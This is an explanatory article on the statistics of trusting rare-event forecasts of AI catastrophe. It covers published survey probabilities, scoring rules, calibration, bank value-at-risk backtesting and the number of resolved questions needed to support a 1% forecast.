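# How much track record is needed to trust forecasts of rare AI catastrophes

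## The forecasts in dispute and how forecasts are scored

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. Since 2022, research groups have collected such forecasts for catastrophes from artificial intelligence (events in which AI systems, or people using them, would kill a large share of humanity or do harm on a similar scale). Most respondents are AI specialists or superforecasters (people picked for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics). More recently, AI systems have begun to make such forecasts too. Many of the published probabilities are near or below 1%, and some differ from one another by a factor of ten or more.

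People usually judge a forecaster by a track record, which consists of his or her forecasts on resolved questions and the outcomes. A question is resolved when its outcome is known, so forecasts on it can be scored. A weather forecaster builds up such a record within months. Nobody has one for AI catastrophe, because no such event has occurred, and if the forecasts of 1% are right, nearly all the questions now open will close without one. Any trust in these forecasts therefore has to come from records on other questions, especially rare-event questions, which are about events with a probability of 5% or less. How many of these would be enough is a statistical problem that bank regulators and reliability engineers faced long before AI forecasters did.

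### The published estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants argued in teams and revised their forecasts. In the institute's summary of the AI results, written with Rose Hadshar, the median superforecaster puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert puts it at 3%. The question counted any AI-caused fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

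The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. Wave 9, in May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median probability as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. It also gives the median of four AI models on a similar question, which was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The experts' answers depend heavily on how fast they assume AI will advance. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's write-up of the wave, puts their median for 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

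A Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again, produced much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds in late 2025. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The panel's average probability of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards. It was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%) for dangerous AI capabilities, which the panel rated among the most severe risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm of the same order, such as a global collapse of democracy.

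Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, a question by lbiii (2024) that uses nearly the same terms as the XPT has stood at 2%. The widest gap appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which divided 22 participants into a "concerned" group, who gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and a "skeptical" group, who gave 0.12%. The organisers recruited these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how opinion is distributed among experts in general.

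| Event | Respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reduces population below 5,000 | XPT superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | Hadshar |
| AI reduces population below 5,000 | XPT AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | Hadshar |
| AI kills over 10% of people within 5 years | XPT superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | Hadshar |
| AI kills over 10% of people within 5 years | XPT AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | Hadshar |
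| AI kills over 10% of people within 5 years | LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP experts | – | 62% | – | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | Delphi panel | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks | – | – | Saeri and colleagues |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

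Much of the disagreement between forecasts comes from differences in the event being forecast. The XPT gives the clearest evidence, since the same groups forecast both extinction and catastrophe, defined as the death of a tenth of humanity. For 2100, the superforecasters' median for catastrophe was 5.6 times their median for extinction, and the experts' was 4 times theirs. The experts' median was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for extinction and 5.6 times for catastrophe. The choice of event therefore matters nearly as much as the choice of respondents. Comparing the experts' 12% for catastrophe with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction gives a 32-fold gap, but roughly half of it, on a multiplicative scale, comes from the difference in event. For 2030 both kinds of gap are wider. The experts' figure for catastrophe is 35 times the superforecasters', and the superforecasters' figure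 for catastrophe is a hundred times their figure for extinction.

The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They gave the catastrophe a 2% chance by the same date. The two forecasts are consistent because the catastrophe would have to kill a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people. A headline could report either number as "the risk of an AI disaster" and be describing the same beliefs.

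The same cause probably explains most of the gap between the Delphi study and the others. Saeri and colleagues point out that their threshold of a million deaths is far more lenient than the XPT's 800 million. Their money threshold may be even more lenient. They first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI counted nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would total about $100 billion, though AI would be responsible for only part of it. The Delphi figures are also means, while the XPT and LEAP figures are medians. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. The Delphi panel also consisted of risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, and the study's limitations include the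 possibility that such people worry more than their colleagues.

Different time frames also make forecasts hard to compare, especially when one source gives a yearly rate and another a total. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert puts the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, which adds up to about 7% if it stays constant for 25 years. LEAP's 0.3% is the total risk by 2030.

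Some disagreement remains after all these corrections. Superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT answered the same question about extinction by 2100, yet their forecasts differed by a factor of eight. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, take a similar view of the related dispute over when AI will match humans at most work. They write that definitions explain some of the disagreement, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They add that the field has no resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration.

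Experts who share a definition of catastrophe can still disagree about its probability. The XPT's AI experts in 2022 and LEAP's experts in 2026 gave almost the same probability of catastrophe by 2030 (0.35% and 0.3%), but different probabilities by 2100 (12% and 5%). These were different panels, so the lower figure for 2100 may not mean that any expert changed their mind.

### Scoring a single forecast

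When a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the two most common rules in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. In both, *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*). It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

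If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it does not happen, the Brier score is (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001. If it does happen, the score is (0.01 − 1)² = 0.9801. With natural logarithms, the log score is ln 0.99 ≈ −0.010 if the event does not happen and ln 0.01 ≈ −4.61 if it does. Forecasts of 0.1% and 10% compare as follows.

| Stated probability | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
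|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.30 |

On a single question that resolves without the event, a forecaster who said 0.1% scores better than one who said 1% or 10%, even if 1% was the right probability. Only the average over many questions favours the right probability. If events happen 1% of the time, the expected Brier score is 0.00990 for someone who always says 1%, 0.00998 for someone who says 0.1%, and 0.018 for someone who says 10%. The expected log scores are −0.056, −0.070 and −0.127. The 1% forecast does best under both rules because they are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs.

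However, the two rules differ greatly in how heavily they penalize errors at low probabilities. A tenfold understatement worsens the expected Brier score by less than 1%, but the expected log score by a quarter.

Average Brier scores over mixed sets of questions can also mislead. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate *b*, the frequency with which events of that kind happen, has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and only 0.0475 for events with a 5% base rate. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set with 50 questions of each kind. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the coin flips, and averages about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10, which is lower and therefore better. A forecaster can therefore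 have a good average on a general question set without any skill at predicting rare events.

Scoring forecasts in this way requires a known outcome. Harford notes that the usual remedy for vague predictions, which is to fix the terms, set a deadline and wait, does not work well when the prediction is that everyone will die. Even for lesser catastrophes, the deadline may be decades away. For questions beyond 2030, the XPT's organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", which rewarded participants for accurately predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The AI experts in the top fifth on this measure, only five people, gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. This is at most weak evidence for the lower forecasts. Hadshar reports that superforecasters earned their higher scores by being better at predicting other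 superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent much time discussing forecasts with one another. There is some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but no one yet knows whether they do so over decades.

### Calibration and discrimination

Scores combine calibration and discrimination, though a forecaster can have one without the other. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 1% chance, about 1% of them happen. Analysts usually check calibration by sorting forecasts into bins, such as those near 1%, and counting how often the event occurred in each. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

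Paleka and colleagues use the example of a conclave to show how much calibration and discrimination can differ. One hundred cardinals are eligible, exactly one will become pope, and forecasters answer the question "Will Cardinal X become pope?" for each. A forecaster who knows nothing about the candidates gives each a 1% chance. Since one of the 100 is elected, this forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. The event happens 20% of the time in the 10% bin and never in the 0.5% bin. This forecaster scores worse on a calibration check, even though their forecasts are more useful to anyone who wants to know who will be pope.

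The informed forecaster scores better here under both rules. The forecaster who says 1% throughout has an average Brier score of 0.0099 and an average log score of −0.056, while the informed forecaster has 0.0085 and −0.032. The informed forecaster fails the calibration check because the 10% bin is too small. It holds five candidates, at most one of whom could win, so the observed frequency could only be 0% or 20% and could not have matched the forecast. Any record with few questions at a given probability has the same problem.

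Repeating the base rate works when forecasting which cardinal will become pope, because everybody knows that one of them will, but AI catastrophe has no base rate. If a forecaster is well calibrated on events with a long history because they look up how often those events happen, that doesn't show they can estimate a probability when there is nothing to look up. To show that, they would need to do well on questions where the base rate was missing or misleading.

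### Three claims a track record might support

Whether a track record is long enough depends on what someone wants to conclude from it, and people can mean different things when they say they trust a forecast of 1%.

People who say they trust a 1% forecast may mean that the risk is no higher than 1%. That is enough for a regulator who has to keep a risk under some ceiling. The evidence for it is a long run of comparable questions on which the event did not happen. A forecaster who regularly exaggerates risks can pass this test, because someone who says 1% about things that happen once in 10,000 cases never understates the risk. Every question without an event is evidence that the risk is below the ceiling, which keeps down the number of questions needed, provided that the true frequency is well below the ceiling.

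They may mean that 1% is right to within a stated factor, say a factor of two, so that the truth lies between 0.5% and 2%. Anyone who weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent needs something like this. The record must then also rule out probabilities that are too low, and a record without any events cannot do that, since it fits 0.01% even better than it fits 1%. So events have to accumulate, which happens slowly. On 200 independent questions, each with a true probability of 1%, one expects two events, but chance alone will produce none in 13% of such records and four or more in 14%. The factor must also be small enough to distinguish the forecasts in dispute. The XPT's two medians for extinction, 0.38% and 3%, can both be right only if the factor is greater than 2.8.

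Or they may mean only that one forecaster is better than another, for instance that superforecasters deserve more weight than AI experts on this subject. Testing this requires both to answer the same questions. The number of questions needed depends on how far apart their answers are and how often the forecast events occur. Ranking two forecasters who nearly agree can take a very large number of questions, but far fewer can be enough if one says 0.1% and the other says 5%. The ranking doesn't establish the size of the risk, because the better forecaster can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

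Each of these claims takes a different number of resolved questions to support, so a record that is ample for one may be nearly useless for another.

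## What backtests of bank risk models can detect

Since about 1998, large banks have been able to use their own risk models to calculate the capital they must hold against losses on the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. A model that understates the risk lets a bank hold too little capital, so supervisors check the models' forecasts of 1% events. A bank makes a new forecast every trading day and learns the outcome a day later, which gives supervisors far more data than anyone who forecasts AI catastrophes has. Even so, a year of these forecasts reliably exposes only large errors.

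Supervisors check a figure called value-at-risk. A bank's one-day 99% value-at-risk is the loss that, according to its model, it has a 1% chance of exceeding over the next day. If the figure is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million, that day is an exception. A backtest counts the exceptions over a past period and compares the count with what the model implies. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set the international rules for this count. The bank moves the threshold every day to keep the probability at 1%, so a year of trading yields about 250 forecasts with the same stated probability, and a backtest in effect checks the calibration of that one large group.

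Chance can lead a supervisor to reject an accurate model after an unlucky year or pass an inaccurate one after a lucky year. A test's power is the probability that it rejects a model that is wrong by a given amount, so a test with 60% power against some error misses that error 40% of the time. With a fixed number of days, changing the cut-off to reduce one kind of mistake increases the other, so reducing both requires more data.

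### Kupiec's test

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, set out what is now the standard test of an exception count, often called the proportion-of-failures test. It compares how probable the observed count is at the frequency actually observed with how probable it is at the frequency the model claims:

*LR* = 2 [ *x* ln(*f* / *p*) + (*T* − *x*) ln((1 − *f*) / (1 − *p*)) ]

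Here *T* is the number of days, *x* the number of exceptions, *f* = *x*/*T* the observed frequency and *p* the claimed frequency. *LR* is zero when *f* equals *p* and grows as the difference between them increases. For an accurate model, *LR* exceeds 3.84 in roughly 5% of large samples, so a supervisor who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate rejects the model when *LR* is above that value.

A bank with five exceptions in 250 days has an observed frequency of 2%, twice the claimed 1%. The first term is 5 × ln 2 = 3.47 and the second is 245 × ln(0.98/0.99) = −2.49, so *LR* = 2 × 0.98 = 1.96 and the model passes. Six exceptions give 3.56, which also passes, and seven give 5.50, which fails. The test can also reject a model for having too few exceptions. A year with none gives 5.03, which fails, although 8.1% of accurate models will have such a year.

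The 5% false-alarm rate is only approximate when exceptions are few. In *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* (Federal Reserve working paper, first version 1997), Lopez found by simulation that with 500 days the cut-off of 3.84 rejects 7.5% of accurate models.

### The Basel error table

The Basel Committee chose a simpler rule that counts exceptions over the last 250 trading days. It published the error rates for every possible cut-off, assuming the days are independent. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in force since 2022, repeats these error rates.

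| Reject the model at | Accurate models (1%) rejected | Models with a true 2% accepted | True 3% accepted | True 5% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more exceptions | 24.2% | 26.2% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A supervisor who rejected models with five or more exceptions would wrongly reject about one accurate model in nine and still accept 43.9% of the models whose exceptions come twice as often as claimed. Kupiec's test, which rejects a model for having too many exceptions only when there are at least seven, misses about three-quarters of those models. If losses follow a normal distribution, the level that covers 99% of days is nearly 25% higher than the level that covers 97%, so a bank whose true exception rate is 3% could be holding much too little capital.

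The table also shows that an accurate model passes, with fewer than five exceptions, 89.2% of the time, while a model with a true exception rate of 2% passes 43.9% of the time. A pass therefore only about doubles the odds that the model is the accurate one. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should still see a one in three chance, after a year that ends in a pass, that the model is the inaccurate one.

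No single cut-off kept both errors low, so the Committee set three zones. Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, where the supervisor normally does nothing. Five to nine put it in the amber zone (yellow in the 1996 document), where both accurate and inaccurate models could produce the result, and the supervisor asks the bank for more information. Ten or more put it in the red zone, which an accurate model enters in about 0.03% of years. There the supervisor automatically raises the capital requirement and may forbid the bank to use the model. To set the capital requirement, supervisors multiply the model's risk figure by 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 after five exceptions, 1.92 after nine and 2.00 in the red zone.

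These steps are meant to bring a model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest a true rate of 2%, which means the model is estimating the 98th percentile of losses instead of the 99th. Under a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th, and raising the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 adds 13%, roughly enough to make up the difference. The Committee made some of the steps larger because real losses have fatter tails than the normal distribution. In 1996 it conceded that such tests have limited power, but it preferred an imperfect rule to pure judgement. The graded penalty lets a supervisor act on weak evidence without deciding whether the model is good or bad.

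The limits are looser for single trading desks. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a desk loses the right to use its own model after more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The Committee's probabilities imply that a desk with a true exception rate of 5%, five times the claimed 1%, would stay within the limit of 12 in about half of all years.

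### What simulations found about power

Supervisors never know a bank's true risk, so they cannot observe how often their tests miss a bad model. Lopez therefore simulated returns from a known distribution, gave them to several risk models and counted how often each test rejected each model. He did 1,000 runs for each case, each with 500 days of forecasts, twice the one-year period used under Basel. In his simplest case, the returns were normal with a variance of 1, and the wrong models assumed a different variance. The true rate at which losses exceed each model's 99% value-at-risk can then be calculated from the normal distribution.

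| Variance the model assumed | True rate of exceptions | Share of runs in which Kupiec's test rejected the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 2.2% | 54.6% |
| 1.25 | 0.46% | 32.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 70.0% |

Two years of daily data are almost always enough to detect a fivefold error, but they detect a twofold error only a third to a half of the time. Across all the experiments, including some with changing volatility, power was below 75% in most cases and often below 50%. Lopez also reports Kupiec's own finding that, with 250 to 500 days of data, the test generally has no more than a 10% chance of detecting that a rate is off by a tenth.

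Testing a more common event can give a backtest more power, but only if the model is also wrong about that event. In the case above, testing the 95% level instead of the 99% level raises the rejection rate for the model with the assumed variance of 1.5 from 70.0% to 94.2%. A model with the wrong variance is wrong at nearly every level, and the 95% level supplies five times as many expected exceptions. In Lopez's second case, the true returns had fat tails, while the model assumed a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Kupiec's test rejected that model in 86.9% of runs at the 99% level, 62.1% at the 95% level and only 8.4% at the 75% level, because the error was mostly in the extremes.

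*Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* (Lopez 1999) found that scoring a model's probability forecasts had about the same power to detect a bad model as older tests that used the same outcomes. Lopez turned each model's output into probabilities for a defined loss and scored them with twice the Brier score. The true model usually scored better than its rivals, and the first version of the paper concluded that scoring was less likely to misjudge a model. The 1999 revision counted only statistically significant differences in scores, which removed the apparent advantage.

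### A forecaster who says 1%

The same arithmetic applies to a forecaster who gives 1% to each of *n* independent questions. Suppose that the true rate is *q* rather than the stated *p*, and that a critic wants a test with 5% false alarms and 80% power. If *q* is the higher rate, the critic needs a cut-off that an accurate forecaster would exceed only 5% of the time, which lies about 1.645 standard deviations above the expected count *np*. The inaccurate forecaster must exceed the same cut-off 80% of the time, so it has to lie about 0.842 standard deviations below *nq*. The standard deviation of the count is √(*np*(1 − *p*)) in the first case and √(*nq*(1 − *q*)) in the second. Setting the two cut-offs equal and solving for *n* gives

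*n* = [ (1.645 √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − *p*) ]²

For a true rate of 2%, the top of the fraction is 0.164 + 0.118 and the bottom is 0.01, which makes *n* about 790. This formula treats the count as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation for small counts. Exact binomial probabilities give about 850 questions, and the critic rejects the forecaster if 14 or more events occur. Over 850 questions, there would be 8.5 events on average if the forecaster is accurate and 17 if the forecaster understates the risk by half.

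When the true rate is 0.1%, the critic looks for too few events. The same formula gives about 450 questions. The exact answer is 473, and the critic rejects if at most one event occurs. With 299 questions, the critic could reject only if no events occurred, and the power would be 74%, slightly short of the target.

Catching a forecaster who says 1% takes fewer questions when the true rate is 0.1%, an error by a factor of ten, than when it is 2%, an error by a factor of two. The errors are almost equal in percentage points (0.9 and 1), but the number of events varies much less at the lower rate. At a true rate of 2%, the count on 850 questions has a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of about 4, so it often falls towards the 8 or 9 events expected if the forecast were accurate. At a true rate of 0.1%, the count on 473 questions is nearly always zero or one, while an accurate forecaster would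 expect 4.7. Exaggeration is not generally easier to detect than understatement. Catching a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 0.5%, which is also an error by a factor of two, takes about 1,940 questions.

| True rate when the forecaster says 1% | Independent questions needed | Reject the forecaster at |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 110 | 4 events or more |
| 3% | about 260 | 6 or more |
| 2% | about 850 | 14 or more |
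| 0.5% | about 1,940 | 12 or fewer |
| 0.1% | 473 | 1 or fewer |

Small errors are practically impossible to detect. Distinguishing a true rate of 1.1% from a forecast of 1% would take about 63,000 questions. This is consistent with Kupiec's finding that a year or two of data is hardly ever enough to detect a relative error of 10%.

A bank accumulates 850 trading days in less than three and a half years, but a forecaster who resolved 50 independent questions a year, all forecast at 1%, would need 17 years to reach 850. The counts also assume independence, and even bank data violate that assumption when exceptions cluster in turbulent weeks. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) therefore treats the right number of exceptions and their independence as separate properties for a backtest to examine.

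### Banks test an easier quantity than the one they need

Supervisors have 250 outcomes a year only because they test one-day losses. A bank's capital has to cover longer periods, since a bank in trouble cannot sell everything overnight, and the 1996 rules based it on the loss over ten days. The Committee still chose one-day outcomes for the backtest, reasoning that a bank's holdings change so much in ten days that the result would no longer correspond to the portfolio the model had assessed.

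Testing one-day losses instead of ten-day losses also made the backtest more statistically informative. A year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods. A model with a true exception rate of 1% would have no exceptions in 78% of such years, and one with a true rate of 2% would have none in 60%, so a year's record could hardly distinguish them. However, nobody directly tests the step from one day to ten, so the backtest will not detect a model that may be right about single days but wrong about how losses build up over ten days.

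The Committee's later rules created a second mismatch. They base capital on expected shortfall instead of value-at-risk, but the bank-wide backtest still counts exceptions to one-day 99% value-at-risk. Expected shortfall is the average loss on days when the loss passes a high threshold, so it reflects how bad the worst days are. Suppose two banks each lose more than €10 million on 1% of days, and on those days one loses €12 million on average and the other €100 million. Although their expected shortfalls are very different, they have the same value-at-risk and, over time, the same number of exceptions, so the backtest would give both banks the same result.

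Ruodu Wang, a statistician at the University of Waterloo, explains in a 2026 article for *ERCIM News* that anyone can test value-at-risk by counting the days when losses exceed it, without knowing how the bank's model works. Expected shortfall has no equally simple check, even with a fixed period of data, because it depends on the sizes of the largest losses, and there are few of them.

### Testing as the evidence arrives

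Kupiec's test and the Basel table assume that the tester fixes the number of days in advance and checks the results once. A supervisor who computes Kupiec's statistic every evening and acts the first time it passes 3.84 will reject far more than 5% of accurate models, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. But *Monitoring Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall Forecasts* points out that one-shot backtests cannot be run until all the data are collected and do not show when the forecasts went wrong.

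Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, solve this with e-values. An e-value is the payoff of a bet against the forecaster, priced so that the critic cannot expect to gain if the forecasts are adequate. For a stated probability of 1%, each euro staked returns €100 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, which is a fair bet at 1% and a profitable one if the true rate is higher. The critic starts with one euro, stakes a share λ of the current money on each question and keeps the rest. After each question, the money changes by the factor

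1 − λ + λ*X*, where *X* is 100 if the event happened and 0 otherwise.

A theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that, against an adequate forecaster, the critic's money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20, however often the critic checks and whenever they stop. So a critic who rejects a forecaster when the money reaches €20 has at most a 5% chance of rejecting an adequate one. The guarantee still holds if the critic changes λ from question to question, as long as they set it before seeing the answer.

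A critic who suspects a true rate of 2% stakes 1/99 of the money each time. Every event then doubles the money, and every question without one shrinks it by about 1%. Five events in the first 40 questions would bring it to about €22 and end the test. If the true rate is 2%, the money reaches €20 after about 830 questions on average, and within about 600 in half of all cases. In exchange for being free to stop at any time, the critic must be ready to continue to roughly 1,200 questions for 80% power, against 850 for the test with a single look. Being able to stop early helps most when the forecaster is badly wrong, since at a true rate of 5% the same bet succeeds after about 130 questions on average.

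Like the Basel zones, the running total allows graded responses. Wang and colleagues use thresholds of 2, 5 and 10 for minor, substantial and strong evidence, which limit the chance of a false alarm to 50%, 20% and 10%. They applied the method to expected-shortfall forecasts for the NASDAQ share index from 2005 to 2021. Forecasts that assumed normally distributed shocks failed decisively within months of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Forecasts with fatter tails took longer to fail, and only a deliberately cautious one, set 10% above the best of the others, passed throughout. The test relied on the large losses during the crisis. In a calm period, a forecaster who understates extreme losses can go undetected for years under any of these methods.

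Their test of expected shortfall also requires the bank to report its value-at-risk. Wang and Yu (2026) remove that requirement in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, but only by assuming that losses either are independent draws from one distribution or follow a particular kind of time-series model.

Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, simulated how many days the method needs. One set of simulations used the 99% level and exponentially distributed losses beyond a high threshold. When the bank reported half the true value of both value-at-risk and expected shortfall, 997 days gave 80% power at the rejection threshold of 20. When it reported value-at-risk correctly but only half the gap between value-at-risk and expected shortfall, 6,000 days, or 24 years of trading, were too few. At the 99.9% level, even when the bank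 reported only a fortieth of that gap, 6,000 days gave less than 70% power at the same rejection threshold. Only days with a loss above the reported value-at-risk can add evidence against the bank, and at the 99.9% level there are on average six such days in 6,000.

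## How many independent questions a rare-event forecast needs

A backtest can show that a stated probability is wrong, but a forecaster may pass one only because they answered too few questions to reveal the error. Relying on a 1% forecast therefore requires evidence either that the risk is no higher than 1% or that 1% is about right. If the questions are independent, elementary probability gives the number needed to support each claim. Related questions provide less information, so a real record usually needs more questions than the numbers given here.

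### The rule of three

Suppose that *n* independent questions all resolve without the event, and that the event had the same probability *p* on each. The chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

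*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, who may take a short series of operations without complications as proof of safety. The paper credits the rule to the statistician Hanley, who described it in 1983, and restricts it to series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%, because 13% of surgeons with that rate would also get through 100 operations without a death.

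| Ceiling on the rate | Rule of three | Exact number, no events | Number needed if one event occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 300 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 998 | about 1,580 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The LEAP experts' forecast of 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 belongs in the third row. The XPT superforecasters' forecast of 0.0001% for extinction by the same year is far below the last row, and supporting it would take about three million questions. A forecaster who answered 50 questions a year, with none of the events happening, could support a ceiling of 1% after six years and 0.1% after sixty.

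These event-free records are the shortest that can support a 1% ceiling, and a forecaster may well not get one. The chance that 299 questions pass without an event is only 22% if the true rate is 0.5%, half the ceiling, and 74% if it is 0.1%. So planning on 300 questions is realistic only if the true rate is roughly a tenth of the ceiling. At a true rate of 0.5%, a forecaster needs about 1,940 questions for an 80% chance of establishing the ceiling, as in the backtest of a forecast that is twice too high.

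If the questions differ in probability, the limit applies to their average. A record of 299 questions in which no event occurred could include one question whose event had a 50% chance of happening, as long as most of the other events were nearly impossible. Applying the limit to an AI catastrophe therefore requires a separate argument that the question about the catastrophe resembles the ones in the record.

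### A ceiling is a poor estimate

A decision-maker who puts 3/*n* into a cost-benefit calculation is using the least favourable rate that the record allows. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds this pessimism. Suppose ten separate risks each have a record of 300 questions and no events. The rule gives a limit of 1% for each, and adding these gives 10%, although the 95% limit on the total is only about 1%. If the ten rates added up to 10%, the 3,000 questions would have produced about 30 events.

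*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a related objection from Bayesian statistics. It argues that a limit chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations. It is better to put everything one knows into a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of the rate, then revise it as outcomes come in and use the whole revised distribution. If the prior treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then after *n* questions without an event, the chance of one on the next question is 1/(*n* + 2). After 299 questions that is 0.33%, a third of the ceiling.

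*Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) shows that, for independent events, the upper limit is also the Bayesian result from a prior slightly more cautious than the uniform one, so choosing between the two approaches means choosing a prior. A uniform prior gives the first question a 50% chance of the event, which hardly anyone believes about AI catastrophe. But if the prior starts near the final estimate, the track record can have almost no effect on the result.

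### Right to within a factor of two

Showing that a forecast is right to within a factor of two requires some of the forecast events to happen. The number of rare events has a standard deviation of about the square root of its mean, so after *x* events the relative error in the estimated rate is about 1/√*x*, whether the events came from 500 questions or 50,000.

With few events, the error is large and lopsided, so it is safer to use exact limits from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. After five events, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 1.6 to 11.7, about a third of the observed count to more than twice it. After 11 events, it runs from 5.49 to 19.7, and the lower end is still just under half the observed count. Twelve events, with an interval of 6.2 to 21.0, is the smallest count for which both ends are within a factor of two of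 the observed count.

Observing a dozen events takes about 1,200 questions if the true rate is 1%, and about 12,000 if it is 0.1%. At 50 questions a year, collecting them would take 24 years at the higher rate and 240 years at the lower one.

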